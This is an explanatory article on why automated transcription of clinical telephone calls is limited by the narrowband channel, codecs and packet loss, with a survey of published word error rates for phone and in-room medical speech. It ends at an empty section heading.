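# Speech recognition in clinical telephone calls: how the telephone channel limits automated transcription

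## What does a telephone line do to speech before a recogniser hears it?

Automated transcription of clinical telephone calls uses a speech recogniser, also known as automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, to turn what patients, callers and staff say into text. Clinics use it to draft notes from telephone consultations, and emergency services use it to show a caller's words on the call handler's screen. Automated phone agents also use it to book appointments or ask about symptoms after an operation. An agent built around a transcript has nothing else to act on, so a wrong word can directly affect what it does next.

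The recogniser works on a copy of the voice that has already lost detail in the telephone network. The microphone turns sound into a voltage. The phone (or the exchange, on an old landline) filters that voltage, measures it thousands of times a second and passes the numbers to a codec, the method that compresses speech for transmission and rebuilds it at the other end. Networks along the way may convert the speech from one codec to another. The clinic's phone system then passes the audio to the recogniser live or stores it first, and storage can add another round of compression. *Where Words Begin and End* (Zolkepli, 2026), a study of software that times each word in a recording, notes that companies commonly archive calls as low-rate MP3 files.

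### Sampling and the telephone band

Digital audio is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Capturing a tone takes at least two samples per cycle, so the highest frequency a recording can hold is half its sampling rate. Engineers call this the Nyquist limit:

highest frequency = sampling rate ÷ 2

Ordinary telephony samples sound 8,000 times a second, which limits it to frequencies below 4,000 Hz. Computer Telephony Encyclopedia's *G.711* gives this calculation for the standard landline codec. Most current recognisers take audio sampled 16,000 times a second, which can include frequencies up to 8,000 Hz.

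Sound above the 4,000 Hz ceiling distorts the signal if it reaches the sampler. A 6,000 Hz tone sampled 8,000 times a second produces the same numbers as a 2,000 Hz tone, so the hiss of an "s" would appear as false sound among the frequencies of vowels. A filter therefore has to remove the high frequencies first. Real filters cut off gradually, which is one reason the telephone band stops well short of 4,000 Hz. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telephone standards, puts the band at 300 to 3,400 Hz in its requirements for digital telephones (ITU, 1996), but those limits were set long before, in the analogue era. Voran, in *Listener Ratings of Speech Passbands*, says early digital systems kept the band to remain compatible with the analogue network.

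The analogue limits were a compromise to keep costs down. According to Canadian Audiologist's *Bell Labs and the Case of the Missing Fundamental*, the Bell company asked its engineers how poor the frequency response could be while speech stayed intelligible, and they answered that 3,400 Hz would do for people with normal hearing in fairly quiet places. Jacewicz, Alexander and Fox (2023) report in *Extended High Frequency in Hearing and Speech* that Bell's research located most of the cues to vowels and consonants between 250 Hz and 4 kHz, but also found that frequencies up to 7 kHz contribute significantly to comprehension. The engineers were counting on listeners who could follow whole sentences and guess the occasional consonant.

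### Which sounds suffer

Vowels come through well because the resonances that distinguish them lie mostly below 3,000 Hz. Fricatives, the consonants made by forcing air through a narrow gap, come through less well. Most of the energy of "s" lies above 3,400 Hz. The sounds "f" and "th" are faint, and their energy is spread thinly over a range that extends well past the telephone's upper limit. The telephone's filter can reduce all three to a short, weak rush of noise.

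"S" and "f" are harder to tell apart on a traditional call, but some evidence survives inside the band, such as the way a neighbouring vowel shifts towards the consonant, and people on the phone usually cope. GSMA's *Adaptive Multirate Wide Band* (2020), a technical guide from the mobile operators' trade body that makes a case for wideband calling, therefore overstates the problem when it says the two sounds cannot be distinguished. *Factors Affecting the Accessibility of Voice Telephony for People with Hearing Loss* (2021) puts the speech information available above 3,400 Hz at about 20 per cent more than a narrowband call provides.

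Words that differ only in these consonants become harder to tell apart:

- deaf / death
- first / thirst
- sick / thick
- sore / four
- mouth / mouse

"Fifty" and "sixty" differ in two places, and the line weakens the sounds in both. It also weakens the final "s" that is often the only difference between "tablet" and "tablets". Software can't simply work out the missing hiss from the sound that remains. In *Artificial Bandwidth Extension of Telephone Speech Signals Using Phonetic A Priori Knowledge*, a thesis on rebuilding the lost band, Bauer acknowledges that "s" and "z" can hardly be estimated from narrowband speech.

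### Codecs and lost packets

The basic telephone codec is G.711. ITU's *Pulse Code Modulation (PCM) of Voice Frequencies* (1988) specifies 8,000 samples a second at eight bits each, or 64,000 bits a second. Eight bits allow only 256 levels, which would be too coarse for quiet consonants if they were evenly spaced, so G.711 places the levels closer together for quiet sounds to keep the rounding error small there. In its A-law version, the steps are 2 units wide for the quietest sounds and 128 units wide for the loudest, on a scale that runs to 4,096 in each direction. Some countries use a similar version, μ-law. G.711 degrades speech less than mobile networks do, and on a clean G.711 call most of the damage comes from the band limit.

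| Codec | Samples per second | Approximate band | Kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.711 | 8,000 | 300–3,400 Hz | 64 |
| GSM full rate | 8,000 | 300–3,400 Hz | 13 |
| AMR (narrowband) | 8,000 | 300–3,400 Hz | 5.9–12.2 in typical use |
| G.722 | 16,000 | 50–7,000 Hz | 64 |
| AMR-WB | 16,000 | 50–7,000 Hz | 6.6–23.85 |

AMR (adaptive multi-rate) is the usual narrowband codec on mobile networks. At its 12.2 kilobit rate, it encodes 20 milliseconds of speech in 244 bits, compared with 1,280 for G.711. It uses so few bits because it sends a description of the speech instead of the waveform: the settings of a filter that imitates the throat and mouth at that moment, and an entry from a codebook of short pulse patterns to drive the filter. The receiving phone builds new speech from this description. The result is good enough for human listeners, as its designers intended, but a recogniser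 has to work from the same rebuilt speech.

The background noise that a recogniser receives during pauses may be synthetic. *Adaptive Multi-Rate* (2024), from the European standards institute ETSI, describes a detector in the wideband version of the codec that classifies every 20-millisecond frame as speech or non-speech. During a pause, the phone sends only a rough description of the background noise, and the receiving end generates "comfort noise" to match. Narrowband AMR has the same mechanism.

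Some frames arrive late or never. The decoder fills an isolated gap by predicting its contents from earlier frames, and the ITU added a comparable method for G.711 in 1999. This smooths the sound but does not recover the missing speech. If the missing 20 milliseconds held the burst of a "t", the decoder is likely to stretch the vowel before it, making "eight" sound more like "A".

Most evidence on how much packet loss matters comes from human listeners. *Factors Affecting the Accessibility of Voice Telephony for People with Hearing Loss* reports four experiments with 114 people who had hearing loss and 12 who did not, in which packet loss made speech harder to recognise and more tiring to follow. It also describes an earlier experiment in which losing 20 per cent of packets reduced wideband speech to the level of intact narrowband speech. That experiment had only ten people per group and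 made 60 comparisons, so it is weak evidence that the two were exactly equivalent.

Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026), in *TeleASR-Amharic*, simulated a very bad 2G call. They took studio recordings of scripted customer-service dialogues in Amharic, cut the band to 400–2,500 Hz, added heavy noise and distortion, and silenced one to three stretches of 50 to 200 milliseconds. The error rate of one Amharic recogniser rose from 40.57 to 79.36 per cent. Because the simulation applied all these changes at once, it doesn't show how much the gaps alone contributed. The test also used neither clinical speech nor a real telephone line.

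### Wideband calls, and when they fall back

Better-quality calls have existed for two decades through AMR-WB, a wideband codec that operators sell as "HD Voice". It samples speech 16,000 times a second and carries 50 to 7,000 Hz. ITU (2003) publishes the same codec as G.722.2. GSMA recommends a rate of 12.65 kilobits a second, which is close to that of ordinary AMR, so the codec needs little extra capacity. *Human Speech Intelligibility Measurements over VoIP Channels* (Fernández Gallardo) cites research that found wideband transmission improves automatic recognition and can help human listeners too.

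According to GSMA's guide, a call is wideband only if both phones support the codec, both are in an area where the network supports it, and every network between them passes the wideband speech on or converts it to another wideband format. If any of these conditions is not met when the call starts, the networks automatically choose a narrower codec without notifying the callers. A call can also drop to narrowband partway through if a caller moves out of the wideband area, so that one recording contains both kinds of sound. Calls to traditional landline phones can never be wideband. A clinic's own switchboard may well be what limits its calls, because a patient who reaches it over a G.711 link gets G.711 quality, even with a new phone and a wideband mobile network.

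No regulator or trade body seems to publish the current share of calls that are wideband, and the available figures measure the use of internet-based calling instead. ISPreview's *BT Switch 3 Million UK Homes to Digital Voice* (2026) reports that over 3 million UK households and 80 per cent of BT's business voice customers had moved to internet-based calling by March 2026, ahead of the closure of the analogue network in January 2027. In the United States, the telecoms regulator FCC counted 74.5 per cent of residential and 80.2 per cent of business landline service as internet-based in June 2024. But internet telephony also makes heavy use of the narrowband codec G.711, so these figures don't show how many calls are wideband.

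Mobile calling over 4G, known as VoLTE, is a closer proxy, but its uptake is very uneven. The Philippine Star's *Philippines mobile users still heavy on 3G* (2026) puts the country's VoLTE penetration in 2025 at 30.9 per cent, among the slowest migrations in the world. According to GSMA's *Breaking Through the VoLTE Logjam*, incompatibilities between handsets and networks also force many devices to use older circuit-switched networks for voice. Those networks can carry wideband only where the operator has upgraded them. Tesco Mobile's British customers still use 2G for emergency calls, according to its *Switching off the 3G network*, and Ofcom's *3G and 2G switch-off* reports that UK operators will not start closing 2G until 2029.

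The one direct count of wideband calls is old and anecdotal. In *HD Voice / Wideband audio?*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list, an operator reported that 15.6 per cent of calls were set up with the wideband codec G.722 and about 82 per cent with the narrowband codec G.711. Conor (2018) replied by asking whether the wideband calls were just between the operator's own customers, where wideband would be easier to set up. A clinic that has not inspected its own recordings should probably assume that most of them are narrowband.

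### Why converting the file to 16 kHz restores nothing

Recognisers take 16,000 samples a second, so software has to convert an 8 kHz call before transcription. This step, called upsampling, adds a new sample between each pair of old ones and calculates its value from the samples around it. Each second of audio then has 16,000 samples instead of 8,000, and an audio player will show the file as 16 kHz.

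Upsampling calculates every new sample from the existing ones. Suppose two recordings of the word "sick" are identical except that one has a strong hiss at 5,000 Hz and the other has had that hiss filtered out. Once the telephone has removed everything above 3,400 Hz, both produce the same 8 kHz file. Upsampling then gives the same output for both, and no calculation on that output can determine which recording it came from.

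A file's sampling rate is poor evidence of the frequencies it contains. A call log may show the wideband codec AMR-WB for sound that stops at 3,400 Hz, because the ETSI standard provides for landline speech to be upsampled by a factor of two before it enters the codec. Research labels can also be misleading, as with the "wideband phone" condition in TeleASR-Amharic, which has a 16 kHz sampling rate but a filter that passes only 200 to 3,500 Hz.

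Many experiments on "telephone speech" simulate the telephone line instead of recording real calls. In a typical example, Zolkepli filters a clean recording to 300–3,400 Hz, resamples it to 8 kHz, runs it through a real codec, corrects for the codec's delay and resamples it to 16 kHz. This isolates the effects of the limited frequency band and the codec, but leaves out lost packets, cheap microphones and background noise around the caller.

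### What reaches the recogniser

A recogniser of the Whisper type (Whisper is a widely used model that OpenAI released in 2022) does not take in the samples directly. It first measures how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, every hundredth of a second. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by packing them closely at low frequencies and spreading them out at high ones. In the version Whisper uses, a frequency *f* up to 1,000 Hz has the mel value 3*f*/200, and above that

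*m*(*f*) = 15 + 27 × ln(*f*/1,000) ÷ ln(6.4)

The top of the range, 8,000 Hz, comes to 45.25 mels, and 4,000 Hz comes to 35.16. Eighty overlapping bands divide the 45.25 mels into 81 equal steps of 0.5586, with band number *k* centred *k* steps up. Since 35.16 ÷ 0.5586 = 62.95, band 63 is the first with its centre above 4,000 Hz. **Bands 63 to 80, 18 of the 80, therefore arrive almost empty on a narrowband call.**

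The telephone channel passes only 300 to 3,400 Hz, which removes more of Whisper's 80 bands. Another four are centred between 3,400 and 4,000 Hz and eight below 300 Hz, leaving 50 within the channel's range. Newer versions of Whisper use 128 bands and lose about the same share, including 28 bands above 4,000 Hz.

Losing half the frequency range therefore empties less than a quarter of the bands, which helps to explain why recognisers work on telephone calls at all. The loss affects "s" more than this count suggests, because the energy that identifies it is concentrated in those bands. The empty bands also tend to sit at a flat floor, because Whisper's code clips anything more than 80 decibels below the loudest point, and this pattern is rare in wideband training audio. Such a difference between training sound and incoming sound is called acoustic mismatch. Separate experiments are needed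 to determine how much of the error comes from this mismatch and how much from the lost information.

### How a recogniser gets from sound to words

A recogniser combines two sorts of evidence: how well a word fits the sound, and how likely that word is given the words around it. Older systems kept these in separate parts, an acoustic model and a language model, and multiplied their results:

probability of the words given the sound ∝ probability of the sound given the words × probability of the words

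Whisper and similar models learn both together in a single network. The network produces the text piece by piece, basing each piece on the audio and the text so far, and the trade-off is much the same.

Suppose a caller says "the thirst came on Monday". On a wideband recording, the sound might favour "thirst" over "first" by 20 to 1, while ordinary English usage might favour "first" after "the" by 10 to 1. (These odds are made up for illustration.) Together they favour "thirst" by 2 to 1, and the transcript is right. If the telephone weakens the "th" so that the sound favours "thirst" by only 2 to 1, usage still favours "first" by 10 to 1. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 for "first", and the transcript is wrong.

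The same arithmetic keeps "sore mouth" from being transcribed as "sore mouse". It gives almost no help with "fifty" and "sixty", because either number could follow "I take". So as the sound gets weaker, the transcript depends more on what people usually say, and a mistake can still produce a plausible sentence.

### Counting the errors

The standard measure of a transcript is word error rate (WER). A scorer lines the transcript up with a correct version and counts the substituted words (*S*), deleted words (*D*) and inserted words (*I*), using the alignment that gives the fewest errors. With *N* as the number of words actually spoken,

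WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

Suppose a patient's relative says "he has no thirst and takes fifty units at night", and the recogniser returns "he has first and takes sixty units at the night". It has deleted "no", substituted "first" for "thirst" and "sixty" for "fifty", and inserted "the". With four errors in ten words, the WER is (2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10, or 40 per cent, and the inserted "the" counts as much as the wrong insulin dose.

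Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. In this example it is 11 errors in 47 characters including spaces, or about 23 per cent. This is lower than the word error rate because CER counts only the letters that differ between "sixty" and "fifty", not the whole word. CER is useful for languages that do not put spaces between words or that build long words out of many parts.

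Researchers usually standardise the reference and machine transcripts before calculating WER, so that "50" and "fifty" match. Marilign and colleagues, for instance, turned digits into words and stripped punctuation. WER can exceed 100 per cent, because a recogniser can output more words than the speaker said. One model reached 132.75 per cent on the simulated 2G calls in Amharic.

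## How accurate is automated transcription on clinical telephone calls?

Published word error rates for health-related telephone speech run from under 8 per cent to 63 per cent. The low figure comes from a 2025 study of volunteers who answered an automated health survey by phone, and the high one from a 2022 study of older people whom researchers phoned at home. Nobody seems to have published the error rate of a current commercial recogniser over whole calls with real patients on a known type of line, which is the figure a clinic would most want.

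Recognisers do much better in good conditions. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that the top systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, now have error rates of around 4.4 per cent. The best system's error rate is about 2 per cent on read speech and 5 to 12 per cent on spontaneous speech. In the three linguists' own test, thirteen young men with regional accents, from Bradford and Leicester, chatted in a quiet room with microphones at their necks. Even without a telephone, CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, made errors in around 10 per cent of the transcript. That figure is slightly too low, because it counts a garbled phrase as one error however many words it covers.

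### Hindi helpline calls

The clearest comparison between clean speech and real calls comes from India. *Navigating the Reality Gap* (Chauhan, Solanki and colleagues, first posted December 2025) tested IndicWav2Vec, a 2022 recogniser for Indian languages, on three collections of Hindi speech.

| Collection | Speech | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathbath | Read aloud, high-quality recordings | 11.60% | 3.41% |
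| FLEURS | Read aloud, general sentences | 18.16% | 6.38% |
| Gram Vaani | Rural calls to health and farming helplines | 41.72% | 19.05% |

Gram Vaani is real 8 kHz telephone audio, which the team upsampled to the 16 kHz that IndicWav2Vec requires. It includes 103 hours of training speech, which they used to retrain the recogniser, and a separate three-hour test set. The 41.72 per cent is the score on that test set before retraining. They ran the recogniser without a separate language model, so a finished product would probably do somewhat better.

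Between Kathbath and the helpline calls, character errors rose by a factor of 5.6 and word errors by a factor of 3.6. On clean speech, a wrong Hindi word is often wrong by only one letter or vowel sign, so a reader can correct it. On the calls, wrong words contained more character errors, which makes the intended words harder to guess.

The 30-point gap in error rate between Kathbath and Gram Vaani probably makes the recogniser look better on clean speech than it is. Chauhan's team treats Kathbath as in-domain speech for the recogniser and FLEURS as more general speech. The gap between FLEURS and Gram Vaani is about 24 points. Neither Kathbath nor FLEURS consists of telephone calls, so differences in sentences, speakers and recordings can shift the error rate by 6.6 points without any change to a telephone channel.

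The helpline callers also differ from the readers in almost every respect that affects recognition. They speak spontaneously, in regional dialects, often with noise around them and over poor lines. The difference of 24 or 30 points reflects all of these factors together, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the telephone line.

Some Gram Vaani callers are asking about crops, so the corpus is not quite clinical speech. Chauhan and colleagues call it the closest public stand-in for clinical calls, but warn readers not to take their results as clinical validation. The corpus has no labels for disease names, so they could not check whether the recogniser got those right, which is arguably what a clinic cares about most. They also tested only one design of recogniser and did not try a commercial Hindi service. One available in late 2026 might do much better on the same three hours.

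### Older people on the phone at home

The worst result, which is also one of the oldest, is an average WER of 63 per cent, reported by Diaz-Asper, Holmlund and colleagues (2022) in *Using automated syllable counting to detect missing information in speech transcripts*. They used Google's speech-to-text service to transcribe recordings of 91 English speakers with an average age of 74. Researchers had phoned the speakers at home, on landlines, mobiles and speakerphones, and asked them to talk for a few minutes about a memorable experience or a hobby.

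Most of those errors were omissions, which contributed 47 of the 63 percentage points, while substitutions contributed 15 and insertions 1. The human transcripts averaged 337 words and the machine transcripts 180, so nearly half of what people said was missing. The team wanted to see whether counting syllables in the audio could reveal such omissions. These results exclude 22 recordings that the team removed across the whole study, including six with a WER above 100 per cent.

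For contrast, the same paper gives an average of about 24 per cent for recordings made through a mobile app. It is tempting to read the difference of 39 points as the price of the telephone, but the two groups had little in common:

| | Telephone | App, healthy speakers | App, patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 91 | 79 | 25 |
| Average age | 74 | 22 | 50 |
| Diagnosis | Older people living at home | None | Serious mental illness |
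| Task | Open talk about a memory or hobby | Retelling a story | Retelling a story |
| Average length | 152 seconds | 25 seconds | 29 seconds |
| WER | 63% | 17% | 45% |
| Omissions | 47% | 4% | 15% |
| Substitutions | 15% | 11% | 24% |

In the last two columns, patients and healthy speakers used the same app for the same task, but their error rates still differed by 28 points. Age, illness or articulation can evidently change the error rate nearly as much as the phone supposedly does, so the comparison can't isolate the phone's effect.

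Broken down by type of error, the telephone recordings differed from the app recordings in how much speech Google's service omitted. On the phone, it omitted 47 per cent of the words and got 15 per cent wrong, which is about 28 per cent of the words it attempted. For the patients on the app, it attempted 85 per cent of the words and got 24 per cent wrong, which is also about 28 per cent of those attempted. So when it produced a word, it was about as reliable for the older people on the phone as for the patients on the app. Poor sound could explain the extra omissions, but so could mumbling or sitting a long way from a speakerphone.

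A newer recogniser might well make different mistakes. Harrington and colleagues could not make out 69 passages in their recordings, but CrisperWhisper supplied words for 57 of them. The 63 per cent figure is best treated as a historical result, because recognisers have improved and their typical mistakes may have changed.

### Newer recognisers on phone calls

Three studies from 2025 come closer to current practice, though each has a catch.

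In *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* (Kaiyrbekov, Dobbins and Mooney, 2025), Bland AI's automated agent phoned eight people five times each, making 40 real calls in English. On each call it asked 33 questions, mostly about the person's physical and mental health. The average WER was 7.7 per cent, with 6.4 per cent for native speakers and 9.6 per cent for the three non-native speakers. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then correctly identified 98 per cent of the survey answers from the transcripts.

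This is the best result on a telephone line, but the calls were easy to transcribe. The speakers, mostly members of the research group, played invented characters from a written description, and every question required a number or a choice from a list. Answers like "very good" or "three" are much easier to recognise than a frightened person's account of chest pain.

The scoring method may also have inflated the measured accuracy. Two team members made the reference transcripts by listening to each call and correcting the machine's own version. Harrington and colleagues, who made their reference transcripts the same way with several rounds of review, point out that a transcript can influence what a listener hears. The listener may therefore miss a plausible mistake, which then counts as correct. This bias is hard to measure, but it can only make the recogniser look better.

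In the second study, automated transcription was unexpectedly more accurate on phone calls than on visits. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings* (Yu, Vergez and colleagues, 2025) tested Amazon's general transcription service on recordings of home-care patients in the United States. The word error rate (WER) was 19 per cent for phone calls with research assistants and 26 per cent for visits from clinicians, a statistically significant difference. Staff had rated the audio quality of the two kinds of recording as similar.

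The WER was higher on visits partly because people spoke in shorter utterances. Utterances of four to eight words had a WER of 39 per cent, and they made up 35 per cent of the visit recordings but 25 per cent of the calls. If short utterances were equally hard to transcribe in both settings and the averages count each utterance once, longer utterances on visits must have had a WER of about 19 per cent. Reducing the share of short utterances on visits to 25 per cent would then lower the WER by only about 2 points, out of a gap of 7.

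The rest could come from how research assistants run a call, from clinicians moving around the room, or from the recording method, which Yu's team does not describe. If they recorded the calls with a device beside the research assistant, the assistant's half of each conversation reached the recogniser without going through the phone network. The result is still evidence against a simple rule that phone audio must be worse than audio from the room.

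The third study is the only one with calls from a live clinical service. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) used 21 calls between Dora, Ufonia's automated agent, and patients who had had cataract surgery. Google's Chirp recogniser transcribed the calls with an average WER of 51 per cent, a figure that is easy to misread.

The 51 per cent error rate comes from 123 patient utterances, averaging about nine words, that each contained at least one discrepancy. The team wanted to know which mistakes matter clinically, so they excluded every utterance that Chirp had transcribed perfectly and sampled from the rest. The error rate over all patient speech therefore depends on how many utterances contained errors. As a hypothetical example, if one in five did, and the others were of similar length, the overall rate would be about 10 per cent. If half did, it would be about 25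 per cent.

The same paper gives almost the same average, 50 per cent, for mock consultations that did not go through a phone service. This similarity doesn't show that the phone made no difference, because a different recogniser, Deepgram's Nova-3, transcribed the mock consultations, and the sampling deliberately added utterances that it had transcribed badly.

### Emergency and crisis lines

There is even less evidence on the most urgent calls, although researchers already use transcripts of them. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* (Rao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,057 real calls to a psychological support line in Hangzhou, China. A commercial service from the Chinese company iFlytek transcribed both sides of each conversation. The researchers kept only the caller's words and used language models to detect signs of suicide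 risk in them.

Nobody corrected those transcripts by hand, so the study has no error rate for them. Its best classifier of this kind reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms) of about 80 per cent for high-risk calls, which suggests the transcripts kept much of the meaning. The score does not show how many of the missed callers had said something decisive that the recogniser got wrong.

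Researchers have mostly tested transcription of emergency calls on simulated conversations rather than real calls. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) compared 12 recognisers on 480 recordings that imitate a bystander talking to an ambulance crew before it arrives. Two versions of Whisper did best, but a recogniser's error rate over whole conversations did not always reflect how well it captured the symptoms. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* tested six recognisers on 1,980 samples, made by adding noise to 99 synthetic German dialogues, without a telephone line.

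*EgoEMS* (2025) tested four recognisers on only ten samples of conversation from simulated emergency care, with everyone in the same place. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5, had a WER of 31 per cent when given a prompt that described the emergency setting and told it to ignore background noise. A student project, FURI's *Developing Robust Transcription Models for Ambulance Call Data Using Domain Randomization Techniques* (2025), reported a starting WER of about 53 per cent for Whisper, but it did not describe the audio, so the figure is of little use. No comparable measurement seems to exist for nurse advice lines.

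### In the room and on video

Automated transcription of clinical conversations can work well when the recording is good. In *Automatic speech recognition performance for digital scribes*, Tran, Mangu and colleagues (2023) compared four recognisers on 36 primary-care conversations, recorded in conditions they describe as ideal, and found error rates between 8.8 and 10.5 per cent.

In *Using HIPAA (Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act)–Compliant Transcription Services*, Seyedi, Griner and colleagues (2023) recorded 65 psychiatric interviews over Zoom video calls, with the interviewee's voice on a separate track. Amazon's service had a median word error rate of 8.9 per cent, Whisper about 16 per cent and Zoom's built-in transcription about 19 per cent. A paid human transcription service scored 7.6 per cent against the same reference, so some of Amazon's errors are probably disagreements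 that two careful people would also have. The team made the reference by correcting the Amazon and Zoom transcripts, which gave Amazon an advantage over Whisper.

Error rates were much higher on other recordings made without a telephone. Hwang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate of 25 per cent for Whisper on psychiatric interviews, partly because it left out the filler words that mark a patient's hesitation. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) reports error rates of 61.8 and 27.4 per cent for Whisper large-v3 with its default settings on recordings of real hospital team meetings. The higher rate is about the same as for the older people's phone calls, even though everyone in the meetings was in the same room as the microphone.

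Earlier work shows the same spread. *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy* (2020) reports an average word error rate (WER) of 25 per cent across sessions with 100 patients, with a range from 8 to 74 per cent. *The digital scribe in clinical practice*, a 2021 review by van Buchem, Boosman and colleagues, covers research up to the end of 2020. It found that the best published recogniser for clinical conversations had a WER of 18 per cent, while off-the-shelf systems ranged from 38 to 65 per cent. The reviewers also asked six companies for performance data, and only one provided any.

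The ranges of error rates for phone and non-phone speech overlap almost completely. A clinic can better estimate its likely error rate from who was speaking, how freely they spoke, and how far they were from the microphone than from whether the recording came from a telephone.

| Study | Speech | Telephone line? | Recogniser | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiyrbekov and colleagues, 2025 | English; 8 volunteers playing characters in a health survey | Yes | Bland AI's service | 7.7% |
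| Yu and colleagues, 2025 | US home-care patients, calls with research assistants | Phone calls, but recording method unknown | Amazon Transcribe | 19% |
| Chauhan and colleagues, 2025 | Hindi; rural callers to health and farming helplines | Yes | IndicWav2Vec | 41.72% |
| Diaz-Asper and colleagues, 2022 | English; 91 older people at home | Yes | Google | 63% |
| Ellis and colleagues, 2025 | English; patients after cataract surgery | Live service calls | Google Chirp | No whole-call figure (51% in utterances with errors) |
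| Rao and colleagues, 2026 | Chinese; callers to a crisis line | Yes | iFlytek | Not measured |
| Tran and colleagues, 2023 | Primary-care conversations | No | Four systems | 8.8–10.5% |
| Seyedi and colleagues, 2023 | English; psychiatric interviews | No, Zoom | Amazon / Whisper / Zoom | 8.9% / 16% / 19% (medians) |
| Hwang and colleagues, 2025 | Psychiatric interviews | No | Whisper | 25% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2025 | US home-care patients, clinician visits | No | Amazon Transcribe | 26% |
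| *EgoEMS*, 2025 | Simulated emergency care in person, 10 samples | No | Gemini 2.5 | 31% |
| *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, 2026 | Hospital team meetings | No | Whisper large-v3 | 27.4% and 61.8% |

### Why there are so few recordings to test on

There seems to be no public collection of real clinical telephone calls with checked transcripts. The closest is Gram Vaani, which is partly about farming. Most of the alternatives are acted or synthetic. The *Simsamu dataset* contains French medical dispatch calls in which trainee emergency doctors took turns playing the caller and the dispatcher. *Development of Hybrid ASR Systems* (2022) describes simulated conversations in Arabic, German, Vietnamese and Ukrainian, collected by HYKIST, a German project to help interpreters whom hospitals reach by phone. These are at least telephone recordings,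 sampled at 8 kHz by the hospital phone, according to *Unsupervised Pre-Training for Vietnamese Automatic Speech Recognition in the HYKIST Project* (2023). *Medical Dialogue Audio Transcription* (2025) argues that the lack of public recordings holds the field back, and offers a synthetic English corpus instead.

Health services hold many recordings of real calls, but consent and privacy make them difficult to use and share for research. Chauhan and colleagues left real clinical calls for future work because they would need ethics approval and a way of getting patients' consent. Ellis and colleagues had live calls but could not share them, so they released only their labelled examples from the mock consultations. The Hangzhou line tells callers about the recording before it collects anything, and callers stay anonymous. That was enough for the hospital's ethics committee to approve the research,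 but permission to study a call does not include permission to publish the recording online. Someone calling an ambulance for a relative who has stopped breathing cannot reasonably be asked for either permission during the call.

Researchers who do get access to call recordings work under tight controls. For *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, the team had to listen to 200 ambulance calls inside the dispatch centre. They typed the transcripts by hand, left out anything that identified a patient, and had a senior auditor check each one before it went to the university. The university received only these transcripts, and testing a speech recogniser also requires the audio.

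Another team was able to take recordings out of an ambulance service after an employee there had cut the names, phone numbers and locations from each one. These cuts help protect callers, although a voice can still identify someone. They also remove some of the words that a dispatcher most needs a recogniser to transcribe correctly.

Acted calls avoid these problems but lack some of what makes real calls hard to transcribe. In one of the edited recordings, which appears in *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls*, a caller can't remember the name of the patient's illness, pulmonary fibrosis, until a second voice offers "pulmonary lungs". A trainee doctor playing the caller would probably have known the term.

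## How much of the error comes from the narrow band itself?

For many recognisers, the narrow band probably adds only a few percentage points to the word error rate. In two experiments that changed only the sampling rate, the error rate rose by about three and four points, whereas it was 24 to 30 points higher on the Hindi helpline calls than on read Hindi. Some recognisers do far worse on simulated phone calls, though noise may contribute more than bandwidth.

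Transcription errors on a call can have three causes. The line may remove the sound that distinguished two words, so that no recogniser can determine which was said from the audio alone. The recogniser may get a word wrong because of acoustic mismatch, even when enough sound survives to identify it. The speech may also be hard to transcribe on any line, because it is spontaneous or noisy, or because of the caller's dialect, age, illness or handset.

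Different causes of error need different remedies. Training on narrowband speech can remove the mismatch between the training data and telephone audio, but it can't restore sounds lost in the channel, which the recogniser has to infer from context. A better line would barely reduce errors caused by a dialect that was missing from the training data.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One wideband recogniser on the same recordings, before and after filtering | Lost information and mismatch together |
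| Two recognisers trained on the same speech, one trained and tested at 16 kHz, the other at 8 kHz | Lost information |
| The same two recognisers, both tested on the 8 kHz recordings | Mismatch |
| One recogniser on different narrowband callers | Everything except the band |

Suppose, as an invented example, that filtering raises a wideband recogniser's error rate from 10 to 18 per cent, and that a recogniser trained on filtered speech has an error rate of 12 per cent on the same filtered recordings. Lost information then accounts for 2 points of the increase, and the mismatch between training and test speech accounts for the other 6. The split depends on the recogniser, since one that makes better use of context will get fewer words wrong when the same sounds are missing.

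### The same sentences over a real line

The oldest way to hold the speech constant is to send existing recordings over a telephone line. Around 1990, researchers did this with TIMIT, a collection of English sentences read into a good microphone, to make a second collection called NTIMIT. The speakers and sentences are identical, so any extra errors on NTIMIT come from the line.

*A study of speech recognition system robustness to microphone variations* (Chang and Zue, 1994) used TIMIT speech from a close microphone, a distant microphone and telephone lines. The system classified individual speech sounds, so it could get little help from context. Chang and Zue focused on cases where the training and test recordings came from different equipment, and found that lowering the sampling rate significantly improved performance on band-limited speech. Lowering the rate can't add information, so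 the improvement must have come from reducing the mismatch between training and test recordings.

A real line also adds noise as well as narrowing the band. In *Characterisation and simulation of telephone channels using the TIMIT and NTIMIT databases*, Kamper and Niesler compared matching sentences from the two collections to work out how the line had changed them. They then built a simulator that reproduces the line's effect on each frequency and its noise. Recognisers developed with the simulator were more accurate than those developed with a simple band-pass filter, mainly because the simulator included noise. Comparing error rates on TIMIT and NTIMIT therefore overestimates the error due to bandwidth alone, and a test that only filters clean speech misses some of the error that a real line causes.

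### Training and testing at both sampling rates

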